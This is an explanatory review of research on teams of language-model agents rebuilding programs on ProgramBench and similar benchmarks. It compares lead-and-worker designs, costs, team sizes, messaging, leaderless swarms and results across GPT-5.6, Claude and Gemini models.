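The checking teams are harder to explain. Each checker ran the original program less often in a larger team, but the team's total runs still rose from about 16 to 75. Larger teams were therefore collecting a good deal more information about the program, although Samway and colleagues argue that additional checkers add little new information. The number of edits the lead made in reply to checkers' reports peaked at four checkers, as did the reward. A checker's finding is useful only if the lead goes back and changes something, whereas a planner's finding can shape code that the lead has yet to write.

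These counts fit the results, but they don't prove the explanation. Samway and colleagues could have tested it by telling the lead to check more thoroughly when it had more coders. They also fixed the team size only for Luna workers. If coding teams stop improving because Luna takes over the editing, a team of Sol coders might keep improving at larger sizes.

### Leads that may use twenty workers

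Letting lead agents hire up to twenty workers instead of five mostly raised costs without raising scores.

Leads with minimal prompting added at most 0.7 workers per task, while three-stage leads added between 2.2 and 3.0. The three-stage leads mostly gave the new workers assignments in place of workers they had already used, who received 2.0 to 2.9 fewer assignments per task. The total number of assignments therefore changed by less than one per task, but the work cost more, possibly because each new worker has to learn about the program from scratch.

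This is compatible with the result for sixteen planners. The test covered only leads with minimal prompting and three-stage leads, not leads that delegate only the planning. In the fixed-size experiment, the extra planners also did extra investigating, while the three-stage leads in this test spread about the same amount of work over more workers.

A Sol lead wouldn't have chosen to use sixteen planners on its own. It averaged 3.6 when allowed up to five, so the limit can't have been the only thing keeping the number down. The planning prompt may have had an influence, because it lists four ways to divide the investigation. A user who wants a large planning team probably has to ask for one.

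### What the 70% compares

The abstract of the Cohere paper highlights a team with sixteen planners, or 17 agents counting the lead. This team costs 70% less than a team of five agents that all use the same strong model, and scores only 1.4 points lower. Samway and colleagues don't specify there which five-agent team they mean, and their tables don't include a price for the 17-agent team, but both can be worked out from the figures they give.

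The 17-agent team scores 0.618, which is 7.1% more than 0.577. The all-Sol three-stage team whose lead keeps working scores 0.632, 1.4 points higher, and costs $2.55 a task. Taking 70% off that cost leaves about $0.77 a task for the 17-agent team.

The cost of $0.77 a task is consistent with the paper's claim that the 17-agent team is "roughly 4×" more efficient than the three-stage team. At that cost, the 17-agent team gains 4.1 points over the solo agent for about $77 across the benchmark. That is 5.3 points per $100, about four times the three-stage team's 1.3.

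The all-Sol planning team doesn't fit the 70% saving. It scores 0.636, which is 1.8 points ahead rather than 1.4, and costs $1.24. Cutting that by 70% would leave $0.37, which is less than Sol alone costs.

The 70% saving is therefore relative to a team that no informed user would choose, since the all-Sol planning team scores as well at half the cost. The 17-agent team is about 38% cheaper than that planning team and scores 1.8 points lower.

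The table below breaks the saving into steps, starting from the expensive team and changing one thing at a time. All four teams have a Sol lead that keeps working. The last row and the changes in cost are calculated from the paper's figures.

| Workers | Reward | Cost per task | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol, all three stages | 0.632 | $2.55 | |
| Sol, planning only | 0.636 | $1.24 | −$1.31 |
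| Luna, planning only | 0.605 | $0.50 | −$0.74 |
| Sixteen Luna, planning only | about 0.618 | about $0.77 | +$0.27 |

When the changes are applied in this order, delegating less accounts for $1.31 of the $1.78 saved, or almost three quarters, and does not lower the reward. Switching to Luna saves another $0.74 but lowers the score by 3.1 points. Extra planners then add $0.27 to the cost and recover 1.3 of those points.

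How much of the saving comes from each change depends on which is made first, though. Replacing the three-stage team's workers with Luna first would cut the cost from $2.55 to $0.72, which is more than the whole 70% saving. It would also cut the reward from 0.632 to 0.581, about the same as a solo agent's. Then delegating only the planning stage would save a further $0.22 and raise the reward to 0.605. In this order, cheaper workers would account for nearly all of the saving, but the team wouldn't be worth paying for until the second change. Both changes matter, and a user with an all-Sol three-stage team should stop delegating the later stages before considering a cheaper model.

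The added planners probably account for about half of the extra $0.27. If three or four Luna planners cost about 4 cents, as estimated earlier from their token counts, sixteen cost about 18 cents, or 14 cents more. That leaves roughly 13 cents for the lead, which has to read all the reports and reread them at every later step.

The 17-agent team costs about twice as much as the guided solo Sol agent ($0.77 compared with $0.38) and scores 4.1 points higher. Two independent attempts by the solo agent would cost about the same as the team, and by the earlier estimate, keeping the better attempt would give at most 0.610. The team scores 0.8 points above that limit, so it is one of the better candidates for a team that beats repeated attempts at equal cost. However, that margin is small given that the team has only one run.

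A user can match the result of sixteen Luna planners, which cost $0.77 per task, with smaller teams. Suppose the lead waits for its workers, and the user assigns Sol planners to a random half of the tasks and three or four Luna planners to the other half. The average reward would be 0.618 (halfway between 0.634 and 0.601) and the average cost $0.76 (halfway between $1.12 and $0.40). Sixteen Luna planners are therefore a reasonable choice at that price, but no better than this mix.

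### Up to 1,024 agents without a lead

Sixteen workers is a small team compared with those in some other research. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) ran up to 1,024 agents on a single ProgramBench task. Their system, built at Microsoft Research, has no lead. Every agent receives the same instructions apart from its name, and each finds its own work.

An agent first runs the original program in an area that no agent has covered, then claims that area on a shared board. It writes the code in a private copy of the project and compares its version with the original on the same inputs. Then it merges its changes into the main copy and looks for the next gap. If a merge fails because another agent has changed the same lines, the agent must reconcile the two versions before trying again.

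The board also lists confirmed facts about the program and ideas that failed. Agents are told that failed ideas are the most valuable entries, because they save everyone else from trying them. Most entries are limited to 100 characters, and every other agent receives each one while working. Agents can also send each other direct messages, mainly to settle who does what when two claims overlap.

Zhan and colleagues chose the five ProgramBench tasks on which leading models score lowest: FFmpeg, PHP, the molecular simulator gromacs, the document converter pandoc and the code indexer ctags. Every agent was GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort, one setting higher than in the Cohere study. Each team had six hours. The table shows the share of hidden tests each team passed.

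| Agents | Average of the five programs | Pandoc |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.3% | 33.9% |
| 8 | 20.7% | |
| 32 | 26.5% | |
| 128 | 28.8% | 50.9% |
| 1,024 | | 55.1% |

Eight agents averaged only 1.4 points more than one agent across five tasks, which could easily be luck. If scores on these programs vary between runs as much as they did in the Cohere study, two runs of the same team would typically differ by about 3 points on that average. The 9.5-point gain from 128 agents probably isn't luck, though Pandoc accounts for more than a third of it.

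The small gain from eight agents is consistent with the results of Samway and colleagues, who found that teams of up to six agents helped less on hard tasks than on easy ones. Programs this large may need more agents to get enough of the work done. Pandoc, the smallest of the five, has about 104,000 lines of code, twelve times the median for the benchmark.

Larger teams were also faster. On pandoc, the team of 128 had passed 30% of the tests after half an hour. The team of 32 took an hour, the team of eight took an hour and a half, and the single agent didn't reach 30% in the first two hours. Zhan and colleagues started the agents one at a time, 30 seconds apart for the first hour, so only about 60 of the 128 were running when that team reached 30%.

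Zhan and colleagues held time fixed but not spending, and they report no dollar costs. A single agent worked for the full six hours because the system told it to continue whenever it tried to stop. Allowing for the staggered start, 128 agents had about 700 hours of working time between them, more than a hundred times as much. On pandoc, 1,024 agents had about seven times as much again and gained another 4.1 points. This evidence is useful to someone with a deadline and a very large budget, but it helps little with the Cohere study's question of where to spend the next dollar.

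Still, all of these agents write code, and their teams kept improving long after Cohere's coding teams had stopped. The agents were stronger, since each was Sol rather than Luna. Each Agensh agent also studies its area of the original program before writing anything, and afterwards tests its own work against it. A Cohere coder received its part of the plan from the lead and ran the original about once. Adding Agensh agents therefore adds investigation and checking as well as coding, whereas Cohere's single lead did the same amount of both however many coders it had.

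The agents also took over the job of combining the work, in roles that their instructions had not assigned. In the team of 128, some picked reviewers who knew the relevant part of the program and went back to the same ones later. Two agents working on pandoc agreed that the author of a change would test it and a colleague would verify and merge it, and other agents adopted this procedure. With 1,024 agents, several specialised in merging, and an agent with finished code would contact a few of them and hand it to the first that replied.

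### A scaling law from distributed computing

Engineers have long known that adding computers to a job has limits. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) applies what engineers learned to teams of AI agents. A distributed system is a group of computers that work on one job by exchanging messages. Each computer has its own memory and can fail. A team of agents fits that description fairly well. The paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on 18 November 2026, after a preprint in March that describes the experiments below.

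Their starting point is Amdahl's law, which gives the most that extra processors can speed up a fixed amount of work:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that can be divided, and s is the number of processors, or in this case agents. The remaining share, 1 − p, has to be done in sequence, so adding agents doesn't shorten it.

Suppose a job would take one agent 100 minutes, and 90 of those minutes can be divided among several agents. With four agents, the divided part takes 22.5 minutes and the whole job takes 32.5, about three times faster. With sixteen agents, the job takes 15.6 minutes, about six times faster. No number of agents can finish it in less than 10 minutes, because that part can't be divided. If only 50 of the 100 minutes can be divided, four agents need 62.5 minutes and sixteen need 53, so adding the last twelve agents saves less than ten minutes.

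Mieczkowski and colleagues tested the law on teams of one to five agents. Each team used a single model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. The teams wrote a mathematics library, analysed simulated data or drew a picture in code. Each job had twenty parts. The version that was easiest to divide had eighteen independent parts, while the hardest had sixteen that depended on one another.

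When the researchers assigned the parts in advance, the speedups followed the predicted order. Jobs with mostly independent parts sped up most, and jobs with mostly dependent parts hardly sped up. Even on the most divisible jobs, the typical speedup was 2.19, significantly below the law's upper limit. On the jobs hardest to divide, the teams used 5.8 times as many tokens as one agent on average and finished only 1.13 times as fast.

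Teams that had to divide the work among themselves did worse than teams with assigned parts. Their median speedup was 0.88, slower than a single agent, compared with 1.36 for the other teams. Agents overwrote each other's files and started on parts whose dependencies weren't ready. The median number of failed tests along the way was 19, compared with 4. The one advantage of letting agents choose their work was that a fast agent could pick up a part that a slow one hadn't reached.

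Amdahl's law is about time, not quality, and assumes a fixed amount of work, so it describes Cohere's coders better than its planners. A lead with sixteen coders divides one fixed plan into smaller pieces, and one agent still has to combine them. Each planner runs the original program seven times, so sixteen planners do more work than two and find out more about the program, rather than finishing the same work faster. Gustafson's law covers workloads that grow in this way, but Mieczkowski and colleagues leave it for future research.

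The planners' gains shrink for a different reason. The most important facts about a program are probably the easiest to find, so each new planner is left with rarer cases that fewer of the hidden tests cover. All the planners also report to a single lead. Their reports total 75,000 characters and still fit easily in the lead's context window, but several hundred planners writing reports of the same length would send it more than a million characters.

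A team without a lead avoids that bottleneck but has another, because any two agents might need to coordinate. There are 120 pairs among 16 agents and more than 500,000 among 1,024. The self-organised teams that Mieczkowski and colleagues tested had problems with only five agents, while those of Zhan and colleagues kept improving past a hundred. Newer models may explain part of the difference. The Agensh agents also worked in private copies, with software that refused conflicting merges, so they couldn't silently overwrite each other. Zhan and colleagues didn't run the same agents under a lead, so it's unclear whether a lead would have held the larger teams back.

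## Waiting, working in parallel and sending messages

In most of the Cohere teams, agents exchanged information only when the lead assigned work and when the worker reported back. Samway and colleagues varied this arrangement by comparing leads that wait for their workers with leads that keep working, and by letting agents message each other during the work.

Suppose a Sol lead rebuilding jq reads the documentation for one minute, then assigns three investigations that will take one, two and three minutes. A blocking lead stops until the reports come in. If it starts all three workers in the same step, they run in parallel and the lead has all three reports at minute four. If it starts them in separate steps, each worker has to finish before the next one begins, so the lead doesn't have all three reports until minute seven.

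An asynchronous lead gets only the workers' identifiers back at minute one and keeps working, perhaps writing the code that reads files. When a worker finishes, the harness adds the worker's report to the output of the lead's next command, so the reports arrive soon after minutes two, three and four. This lead is never idle, but a late report may conflict with code it has already written or interrupt other work.

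The table shows the average running time per task, in minutes, when Sol fills every role.

| Sol set-up | Solo agent | Team, lead keeps working | Team, lead waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal prompting | 1.9 | 2.6 | 6.5 |
| Guided, planning | 2.5 | 5.1 | 4.7 |
| Guided, coding | 2.5 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| Guided, checking | 2.5 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| Guided, three-stage | 2.5 | 7.6 | 9.5 |

The teams all took longer than the solo agent, even though their workers ran in parallel, because they did much more work. The asynchronous three-stage team made six times as many tool calls as the solo agent and took three times as long.

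Letting the lead keep working instead of waiting cut the time taken by 60% under minimal prompting and by 20% in three-stage teams. It saved almost no time in coding teams and made planning and checking teams slightly slower. A planning lead can't write its plan until it has every report, so working while it waits doesn't let it finish much earlier, and its own investigating adds to the work.

Some teams with a Terra lead were faster than Terra alone. The team with Luna planners and a lead that waits took 3.0 minutes, while the guided solo agent took 3.4. But a bare Terra agent took 3.1 minutes and a bare Sol agent took 1.9, even though Terra made fewer tool calls. Running times therefore depend on how much a model writes at each step and how fast OpenAI serves it, as well as on the team's design.

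### Leads that finish too early

Under minimal prompting, the asynchronous Sol team scored about 6 points lower than the blocking team. The prompt for an asynchronous lead includes instructions to keep making progress while its workers run and to wait only when it has nothing else useful to do, but no instruction to read every report before finishing. In the runs that Samway and colleagues inspected, asynchronous leads often acted on partial results or ended the task while workers were still running, which a blocking lead can't do.

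The three-stage prompt includes an instruction for the lead to collect every report before moving on, and the two kinds of lead scored within 0.1 points of each other under that prompt. The prompts for planning, coding and checking teams contain the same instruction, and the difference there was at most 0.9 points. These prompts also change much else about how the lead works, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that instruction. Adding only that instruction to the minimal prompt would have been a cleaner test.

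Under minimal prompting, Terra teams lost only 0.2 points and Luna teams only 0.1, while a team with a Sol lead and Luna workers lost 1.1. Leaving early may matter less when the missing reports come from a weaker model.

Outside research also found that parallel work doesn't necessarily save time. In *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, Geng and Neubig (2026) built a team in which a manager assigns work to several engineers, each with a private copy of the project. On Commit0-Lite, a manager with four engineers, all Claude Sonnet 4.5, raised the score from 53.1% to 59.1% but also increased the running time from about 12 minutes to 26. On PaperBench, where agents reproduce research papers, a team with two engineers scored 63.3% in 35 minutes, compared with 57.2% in 30 minutes for one agent. The engineers worked at the same time, but the manager had to merge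 their changes one after another.

Geng and Neubig also varied how much checking the team did on eight of the Commit0 libraries. When the manager reviewed every round of work, the team passed 60.2% of the tests in 61 minutes. When engineers checked their own work, it passed 55.1% in 37 minutes. When everyone was prompted to hurry, it passed 54.0% in 32 minutes. As with Cohere's minimally prompted Sol teams, the slower teams scored higher.

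### Messages during the work

To test messaging, Samway and colleagues gave every agent in an asynchronous team a `send_message` tool, which could reach any running agent. The table shows the results for three-stage teams. The last column compares each team with the same team without the tool.

| Lead and workers | Messages per task, worker to lead | Messages per task, worker to worker | Workers' calls that failed | Workers' questions answered | Change in reward, points |
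|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol, Sol | 14.2 | 0.7 | 1% | 74% | +0.4 ± 1.2 |
| Sol, Luna | 12.4 | 0.2 | 55% | 16% | −1.3 ± 1.2 |
| Terra, Terra | 11.7 | 0.3 | 0% | 28% | −1.4 ± 1.5 |
| Terra, Luna | 12.8 | 0.3 | 50% | 20% | −3.5 ± 1.5 |
| Luna, Luna | 10.4 | 0.3 | 50% | 9% | −7.1 ± 2.3 |

In all-Sol teams, 84% of the messages went from workers to the lead, and only 4% passed between workers. When Samway and colleagues told workers to treat the other agents as collaborators, the number of messages between Sol workers rose from 0.7 to 1.0 per task.

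Most messages to the lead were progress reports, and the lead would have received the workers' results anyway. Under minimal prompting, the typical Sol message came when the worker was 82% of the way through its run, shortly before its final report. Three-stage workers sent messages earlier, typically at 61%, and these contained interim findings, reports of failed checks and questions.

Workers most often asked where to find the spare copy of the original program after their build had overwritten the first one. Sol leads, which had the location in their instructions, usually replied within seconds. A line in each assignment would have given workers the location from the start, so the question reflected missing information more than a need for conversation.

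The reply rates are approximate because Samway and colleagues counted a worker's question as answered if the lead wrote to that worker before the worker sent anything else, whatever the lead's message was about.

About half of the Luna workers' calls failed, usually because they put the recipient under the wrong argument name or wrote to an agent that didn't exist, such as "agent_lead". Failed calls can't fully explain Luna's loss, since Luna workers under a Sol lead failed just as often and their team lost only 1.3 points. The all-Luna team's score fell to about 0.33, below the 0.374 of a single guided Luna agent. A tool that was easier to call might have caused a smaller loss, but the Sol result doesn't have that problem and still shows no benefit.

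Other studies have found that coding agents benefit little from messages. In *CooperBench* (2026), agents spent up to 20% of their steps communicating. Their messages reduced conflicting edits but didn't make their joint work succeed more often. Many messages were repetitive or false, and many questions went unanswered.

In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave two agents separate requests from different developers working on the same project. In the hardest cases, the requests required conflicting changes to the same code, although a single solution could satisfy both. One Claude Opus 4.8 agent given both requests succeeded 62% of the time. Two agents working in parallel, each unaware of the other, succeeded 16% of the time, and giving them a message channel raised this only to 20%. When the agents worked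 one after the other, with the second starting from the first one's code, they succeeded 54% of the time and used about as many tokens as agents working in parallel without messages.

The agents usually wrote about the right subject, but they didn't read their messages in time. They never read about a third of them, and saw only 21% to 23% before making their first edit. Results were much better when each agent also knew the other's request. Most pairs then agreed on who would change the disputed code, and pairs that agreed succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for the others. In Cohere's three-stage teams, the lead is supposed to settle this before any worker starts coding, so the workers have less to sort out by message.

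### Agents that share everything they find

*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, September 2026) found a large benefit from communication. In the study, several identical agents worked on the same task with no lead and no assigned roles. Each agent had a private folder, and all of them could read and write a shared directory of findings, failed ideas and scores.

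At the start, each agent claims a numbered slot and writes down an approach that differs from those already claimed. It then records the result of every attempt. The prompt tells agents to take over a teammate's approach only if they are stuck, time is running out, or that approach has clearly beaten their own in a measured, reproduced result. Even then, they should keep one real difference from it. These rules are meant to stop the whole team from settling on one idea too soon.

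The main test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of grid-based games without instructions. An agent must work out each game's rules and goal by playing, and what it learns on one level helps on the next. Park and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which solves few of the 25 public games. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra solve them easily, so a team would have had no room to improve.

Park and colleagues compared each team with the same number of agents working independently, and counted a game as solved if any of them finished it. They estimated the independent result from 64 solo trials per game. If s of n trials succeeded, the chance that at least one of k independent agents succeeds is:

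best@k = 1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n. On a game called FT09, 6 of the 64 solo trials succeeded, so the chance that at least one of three independent agents would solve it is 25.9%. Teams of three solved it in 90% of their trials.

| Agents | Games solved, independent | Games solved, communicating | Independent agents needed to match the team |
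|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4% | 4.6% | 13 |
| 5 | 2.2% | 8.0% | 33 |

A team of k agents therefore did as well as at least 4k independent ones. The teams used nearly twice as many output tokens as the same number of independent agents, but matching their results with more independent agents would have taken 3.8 to 4.9 times the teams' tokens. The gains came from only a few games, as teams of five never solved 21 of the 25. The four they did solve included LP85, which they finished 65% of the time and which no solo trial had solved.

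The teams differed in more than communication. During these games, the harness paused any team member that got too far ahead until the others caught up, and paused agents could still read and write notes. The team prompt also included instructions never to stop early and to try a different kind of approach after three attempts without progress. Park and colleagues describe this prompt only for team members, so part of the gain may come from its general advice.

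Teams also did well on two longer optimisation tasks. One was to pack irregular shapes into the smallest possible rectangle. The study compared 20 three-agent teams with 60 solo agents, so both groups had the same total working time. The best team filled 94.5% of the space on average, and the best solo agent filled 88.3%. One agent sent a message proposing to place each shape where it touched the most others, but its own version was slow. A second agent rebuilt the method from that message alone and made it fast enough to use, and a third extended it to count contact with the walls.

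The other task used GPT-5.6 Sol, the model from the Cohere study. A team of four agents had 96 hours to build the smallest program that could recognise handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy. The team's program was 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 bytes for the best of four independent agents and 2,461 bytes for the best known human solution. The team result comes from a single run.

### When sharing pays

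Park and colleagues explain these gains with a simple model. A task has m steps, and X_ij is the time agent i would need for step j. Independent agents finish when the fastest of them has completed every step alone. In a team, whoever completes a step first passes the result to everyone:

T_independent = min over agents of (X_i1 + … + X_im)

T_team = (min over agents of X_i1) + … + (min over agents of X_im)

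Suppose one agent needs 10 minutes for the first step and 50 for the second, while another needs 40 and 20. Working independently, each takes 60 minutes. If they share results, the first agent solves the first step in 10 minutes and the second agent solves the next in 20, so the team finishes in 30. With only one step, the two formulas are identical and sharing gains nothing. The model assumes that passing on a result takes no time and that agents keep searching in different directions afterwards. If they all copy the same idea, the team has fewer independent searches and loses some of its advantage.

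Agents also need a reliable way to tell whether a result is worth copying. In the games, finishing a level shows this, and in the optimisation tasks agents could ask for a score at any time. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, often gives no such signal until the end. Two communicating agents solved 60.7% of its tasks, and two independent agents solved 62.4%, counting a task as solved if either succeeded. Park and colleagues ran only a few trials there, so the difference means little, but there was no sign that communicating helped.

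Sharing also takes time to help. On the digit task, the Sol team trailed the independent agents for about the first hour. On two of the games, when Park and colleagues divided one agent's usual allowance of moves among five teammates, the team did worse than the single agent.

### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ mainly in what they compared. Park and colleagues compared sharing with no contact at all. In Samway and colleagues' Cohere study, teams without `send_message` still shared a set of files, and their workers still reported to a lead. The study therefore measured the value of extra messages in teams that were already communicating, and its result doesn't show that agents would do equally well without any contact.

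The agents' jobs also differed. Park's agents all worked on the whole task, so any of them could use another's discovery. A Cohere worker studying jq's error messages doesn't much need a colleague's notes on number formats, but the lead needs both, so it makes sense that workers mostly wrote to the lead. Samway and colleagues add that they gave agents the messaging tool in their harness but didn't encourage them to use it, and that a ProgramBench lead can still keep track of the whole project by itself.

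A ProgramBench team may also finish before sharing has had time to help. The Cohere teams averaged less than ten minutes per task, while the Sol team on the digit task needed about an hour to catch up with agents working independently, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

Feedback in ProgramBench is less clear-cut. Agents don't see their scores on the hidden tests, but a team could count the differences between its program and the original and use the count as a running score to decide which version to build on. Cohere prompted its agents to make such comparisons to find faults, not to choose between competing versions.

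Zhan and colleagues came closest to trying Park's approach on ProgramBench. Their leaderless Sol agents received each other's findings automatically, so they didn't have to remember to check for them. In one team of 32 rebuilding PHP, several agents had approved a change when another found an input that broke it. The approving agents withdrew their approval, and the agent that wrote the change fixed it before another merged it. Automatic sharing did little for the team of eight, which barely beat a single agent. The larger teams gained more, but Zhan and colleagues didn't run the same number of agents without communication, so it isn't clear how much of that gain came from sharing.

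## The same tests with Claude and Gemini models

Nearly all of the study's evidence comes from GPT-5.6. To see whether other models behave the same way, Samway and colleagues gave the same tools and prompts to three Claude models from Anthropic and two Gemini models from Google. They ran Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Haiku 4.5 once on all 200 ProgramBench tasks. They ran Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash on a random sample of 10 easy, 10 medium and 10 hard tasks. Both Opus models cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. Haiku costs a fifth of that, and the Gemini models cost slightly less than Haiku.

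The table compares each team with a solo agent under the same kind of prompting. All agents in a team used the same model. A dash means the paper's text and tables don't give the figure.

| Model and team | Tasks | Workers started per task | Change in reward | Cost relative to solo agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, minimal prompting | 200 | 0.3 to 0.4 | about 0 | 1.0 to 1.1 times |
| Opus 4.7, three-stage | 200 | 0.8 to 1.3 | +4.3 to +6.3 points | 1.7 to 2.0 times |
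| Opus 4.8, three-stage, lead keeps working | 30 | – | +5.9 | 2.3 times |
| Haiku 4.5, all ten kinds of team | 200 | 2.5 to 4.9 | −4.1 to −0.4 | 1.5 to 2.3 times |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, three-stage, lead keeps working | 30 | 4.8 | −0.6 | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, minimal prompting, lead waits | 30 | 1.3 | +2.1 | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, three-stage, lead waits | 30 | 4.6 to 4.7 | +3.1 | – |

In the same comparison, GPT-5.6 teams started 3.1 to 5.0 workers per task and gained 2.6 to 8.9 points. Samway and colleagues conclude that extra agents help only when the lead chooses to delegate and can use what its workers return. They cite Opus 4.7 as a lead that doesn't delegate, and Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash as leads that delegate without benefiting.

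### Opus 4.7 works mostly alone

Under minimal prompting, Opus 4.7 started workers in at most about 40% of tasks, although the prompt told it to lead a team of engineers and assign them work. The team setup scored only 0.1 points higher than the solo agent (95% interval: −2.1 to 2.3), as expected given that Opus usually worked alone.

Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (2026) describes the model as more selective about delegating than its predecessor, and advises users who want parallel workers to spell out when to use them. Cohere's coding prompt does this, but Opus 4.7 leads that could keep working still started 0.0 workers per task under that prompt, to one decimal place. They used more workers for checking (1.7 per task) than for planning (0.4), while Sol leads used more for planning than for checking.

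Opus 4.7 still scored higher under most of the team prompts. The guided solo agent scored 0.49, while planning teams scored 0.52, checking teams 0.53 to 0.54 and three-stage teams 0.54 to 0.56. Workers can't have contributed much to the smaller gains. In the planning team whose lead kept working, workers generated 2% of the tokens, yet the team cost $3.72 a task, about 50% more than the solo agent's $2.47. Most of the extra money probably paid for the lead's own work. The team prompts seem to make Opus investigate and test more thoroughly even when it doesn't use any workers.

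This weakens the first of the two conditions. A lead can gain from a team prompt without delegating, at least when the prompt also makes it work longer. A solo agent with the same budget might have gained as much. The gain of the three-stage team whose lead waited is more likely to be a real team effect, because its workers generated 21% of the tokens and its gain was the largest.

Part of that gain comes from a weak baseline, though, because the written procedure lowered the solo Opus agent's score from 0.51 to 0.49. Compared with the minimally prompted solo agent, the three-stage teams gained about 3 to 5 points and the planning teams only about 1.

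### Haiku delegates and gains nothing

Haiku 4.5 delegated readily. Its three-stage teams used almost all of the five workers they were allowed, and its planning teams used 3.7 on average. None of its ten kinds of team beat the solo agent. Checking teams roughly matched it at one and a half times the cost, and the three-stage team whose lead waited took 41 minutes per task instead of 17.

Low ability alone doesn't explain this. Luna, the cheapest GPT-5.6 model, starts from almost the same score with the written procedure (0.374, compared with Haiku's 0.37) and uses about as many planners. But Luna's planning teams gained 5 points, while Haiku's lost between 1 and 3.

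The study doesn't establish why Haiku's score didn't rise. Samway and colleagues would say that Haiku can't use what its workers return, but their only evidence for this is the score itself, so the second condition restates the result more than it explains it. Haiku's workers may have written poor reports, or its lead may have ignored good ones. Giving a Haiku lead reports from Sol workers would help separate these possibilities, but the study didn't include such a team.

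The solo agents also differ widely in how many tool calls they make per task with the written procedure: Luna makes 18, Sol 22, Opus 4.7 56 and Haiku 171. GPT-5.6 agents may stop investigating too early when they work alone, which would leave a gap for planners to fill, while Haiku may already have found most of what it can. This is only a guess, because the counts don't show how many calls went on investigation, but it would also explain why planning has no clear advantage in either Claude model tested on all 200 tasks. The comparison is a fair test for Haiku, which planners didn't help, but a poor one for Opus 4.7, which barely delegated any planning.

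Claude teams also sent fewer messages when the messaging tool was available. Opus 4.7 and Haiku teams sent at most 4.6 per task, compared with roughly 7 to 17 for GPT-5.6 teams. Messages didn't raise GPT-5.6's scores either, so sending fewer is unlikely to have lowered the Claude teams' scores.

### Why the families can't be ranked

The results from 30 tasks are much less certain than those from 200. The minimally prompted Opus 4.7 team had an interval of ±2.2 points over 200 tasks. If results vary as much between tasks in the smaller sample, its interval would be about ±5.7 points. Opus 4.8's gain of 5.9 points would then be barely distinguishable from zero. Gemini 3.8 Flash's gains of 2 to 3 points could easily be due to chance, and Gemini 3.7 Flash could benefit from a team despite its small measured loss. The two Gemini models may not differ in how well they use a team.

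The sample also overrepresents easy and hard programs, which each make up a third of it but only about a seventh of the full benchmark. Teams generally gained most on easy programs, so an average over these 30 tasks can't be compared directly with an average over all 200.

The reasoning settings don't match either. Haiku had a fixed thinking budget of 4,000 tokens, while the other models ran at "medium" effort, a label with no common meaning across companies. Even among Claude models, the same effort level can mean different amounts of thinking, according to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*.

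Anthropic also recommends a higher effort setting than medium for programming with both Opus models. It suggests "xhigh", which is two settings higher. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* links higher effort to substantially more tool use in coding, and says a model at medium effort keeps closely to what the user asked for. Delegating is a tool call, so Opus might have started more workers at a higher setting, though the tests would also have cost more.

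All the models received the same prompts, which keeps the comparison simple but doesn't make it fair. The written procedure raised Sol's solo score by 5.6 points and lowered Opus 4.7's by about 2. A team prompt written for Opus might have produced a different result. The figures come from one setup, so they are better evidence that models differ than of which company's model makes the best lead.

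### Cheap workers within the Claude family

All the mixed teams in the study used GPT-5.6 models, so there is no Claude or Gemini result to compare with the saving from putting Luna planners under a Sol lead. The Claude data give a rough idea of what a similar team would cost, and they suggest a smaller saving.

Opus tokens cost five times as much as Haiku tokens, but a minimally prompted Opus 4.7 agent costs only twice as much per task ($2.81 versus $1.40), because Haiku makes nearly three times as many tool calls. Sol costs at least fifteen times as much per task as Luna. In Haiku's own planning teams, the planners generated about 30% of the tokens. If their share of the cost was the same, they added around 70 cents a task, more than a quarter of the price of a guided solo Opus agent. Luna planners cost about 4 cents a task, roughly a tenth of the price of a guided solo Sol agent. An Opus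 lead might give Haiku narrower assignments and get cheaper reports, but it would have to delegate, which Opus 4.7 seldom did.

The price per token is a poor guide to the cost of a task. Haiku's tokens cost a quarter as much as Sol's, yet one minimally prompted Haiku agent cost almost six times as much per task as one Sol agent and scored 16 points lower. A small part of the difference arises because Cohere ran the Claude models through Amazon Bedrock, which charges 25% more than the normal input price to store text so the model can reread it cheaply. OpenAI and Google charge nothing extra for this storage.

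### One Python file or several

The models also differ in how many source files they write and which languages they choose. Working alone, GPT-5.6 agents typically submitted a single source file and used Python for 86% to 92% of tasks, whatever language the original was in. Opus 4.7 and Haiku 4.5 kept the original language in 69% to 82% of tasks. In the 30-task sample, solo Opus 4.8 and both Gemini models typically wrote five to seven source files.

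These habits could affect how useful it is to divide the coding, because a lead that normally writes a single file has to split the program before it can assign parts. GPT-5.6 leads did some of this splitting in three-stage teams, which typically produced three files and still used Python. A lead that would have put jq's file reader, filter language and output code in separate files anyway could assign them with less preparation.

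By this reasoning, Opus 4.8 and the Gemini models should benefit more from coders than Sol does. The paper doesn't test this, because it reports only minimally prompted and three-stage teams for those models. The closest test is Haiku's coding teams, which used about 2.6 workers and scored 2 to 3 points lower than the solo agent. Keeping the original language wasn't enough to make shared coding better than working alone.

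### How readily newer Claude models delegate

Anthropic has released several models since those in the study. Its *Prompting best practices* lists Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 among the current ones. Anthropic's advice suggests that the tendency to delegate rises in some releases and falls in others. Anthropic says Opus 4.6 delegates so readily that it may start a worker for something a single search command would find. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 start fewer workers by default. *Prompting Claude Opus 5*, also from Anthropic, says that Opus 5 delegates more readily than earlier models and recommends limiting the number of workers where cost matters.

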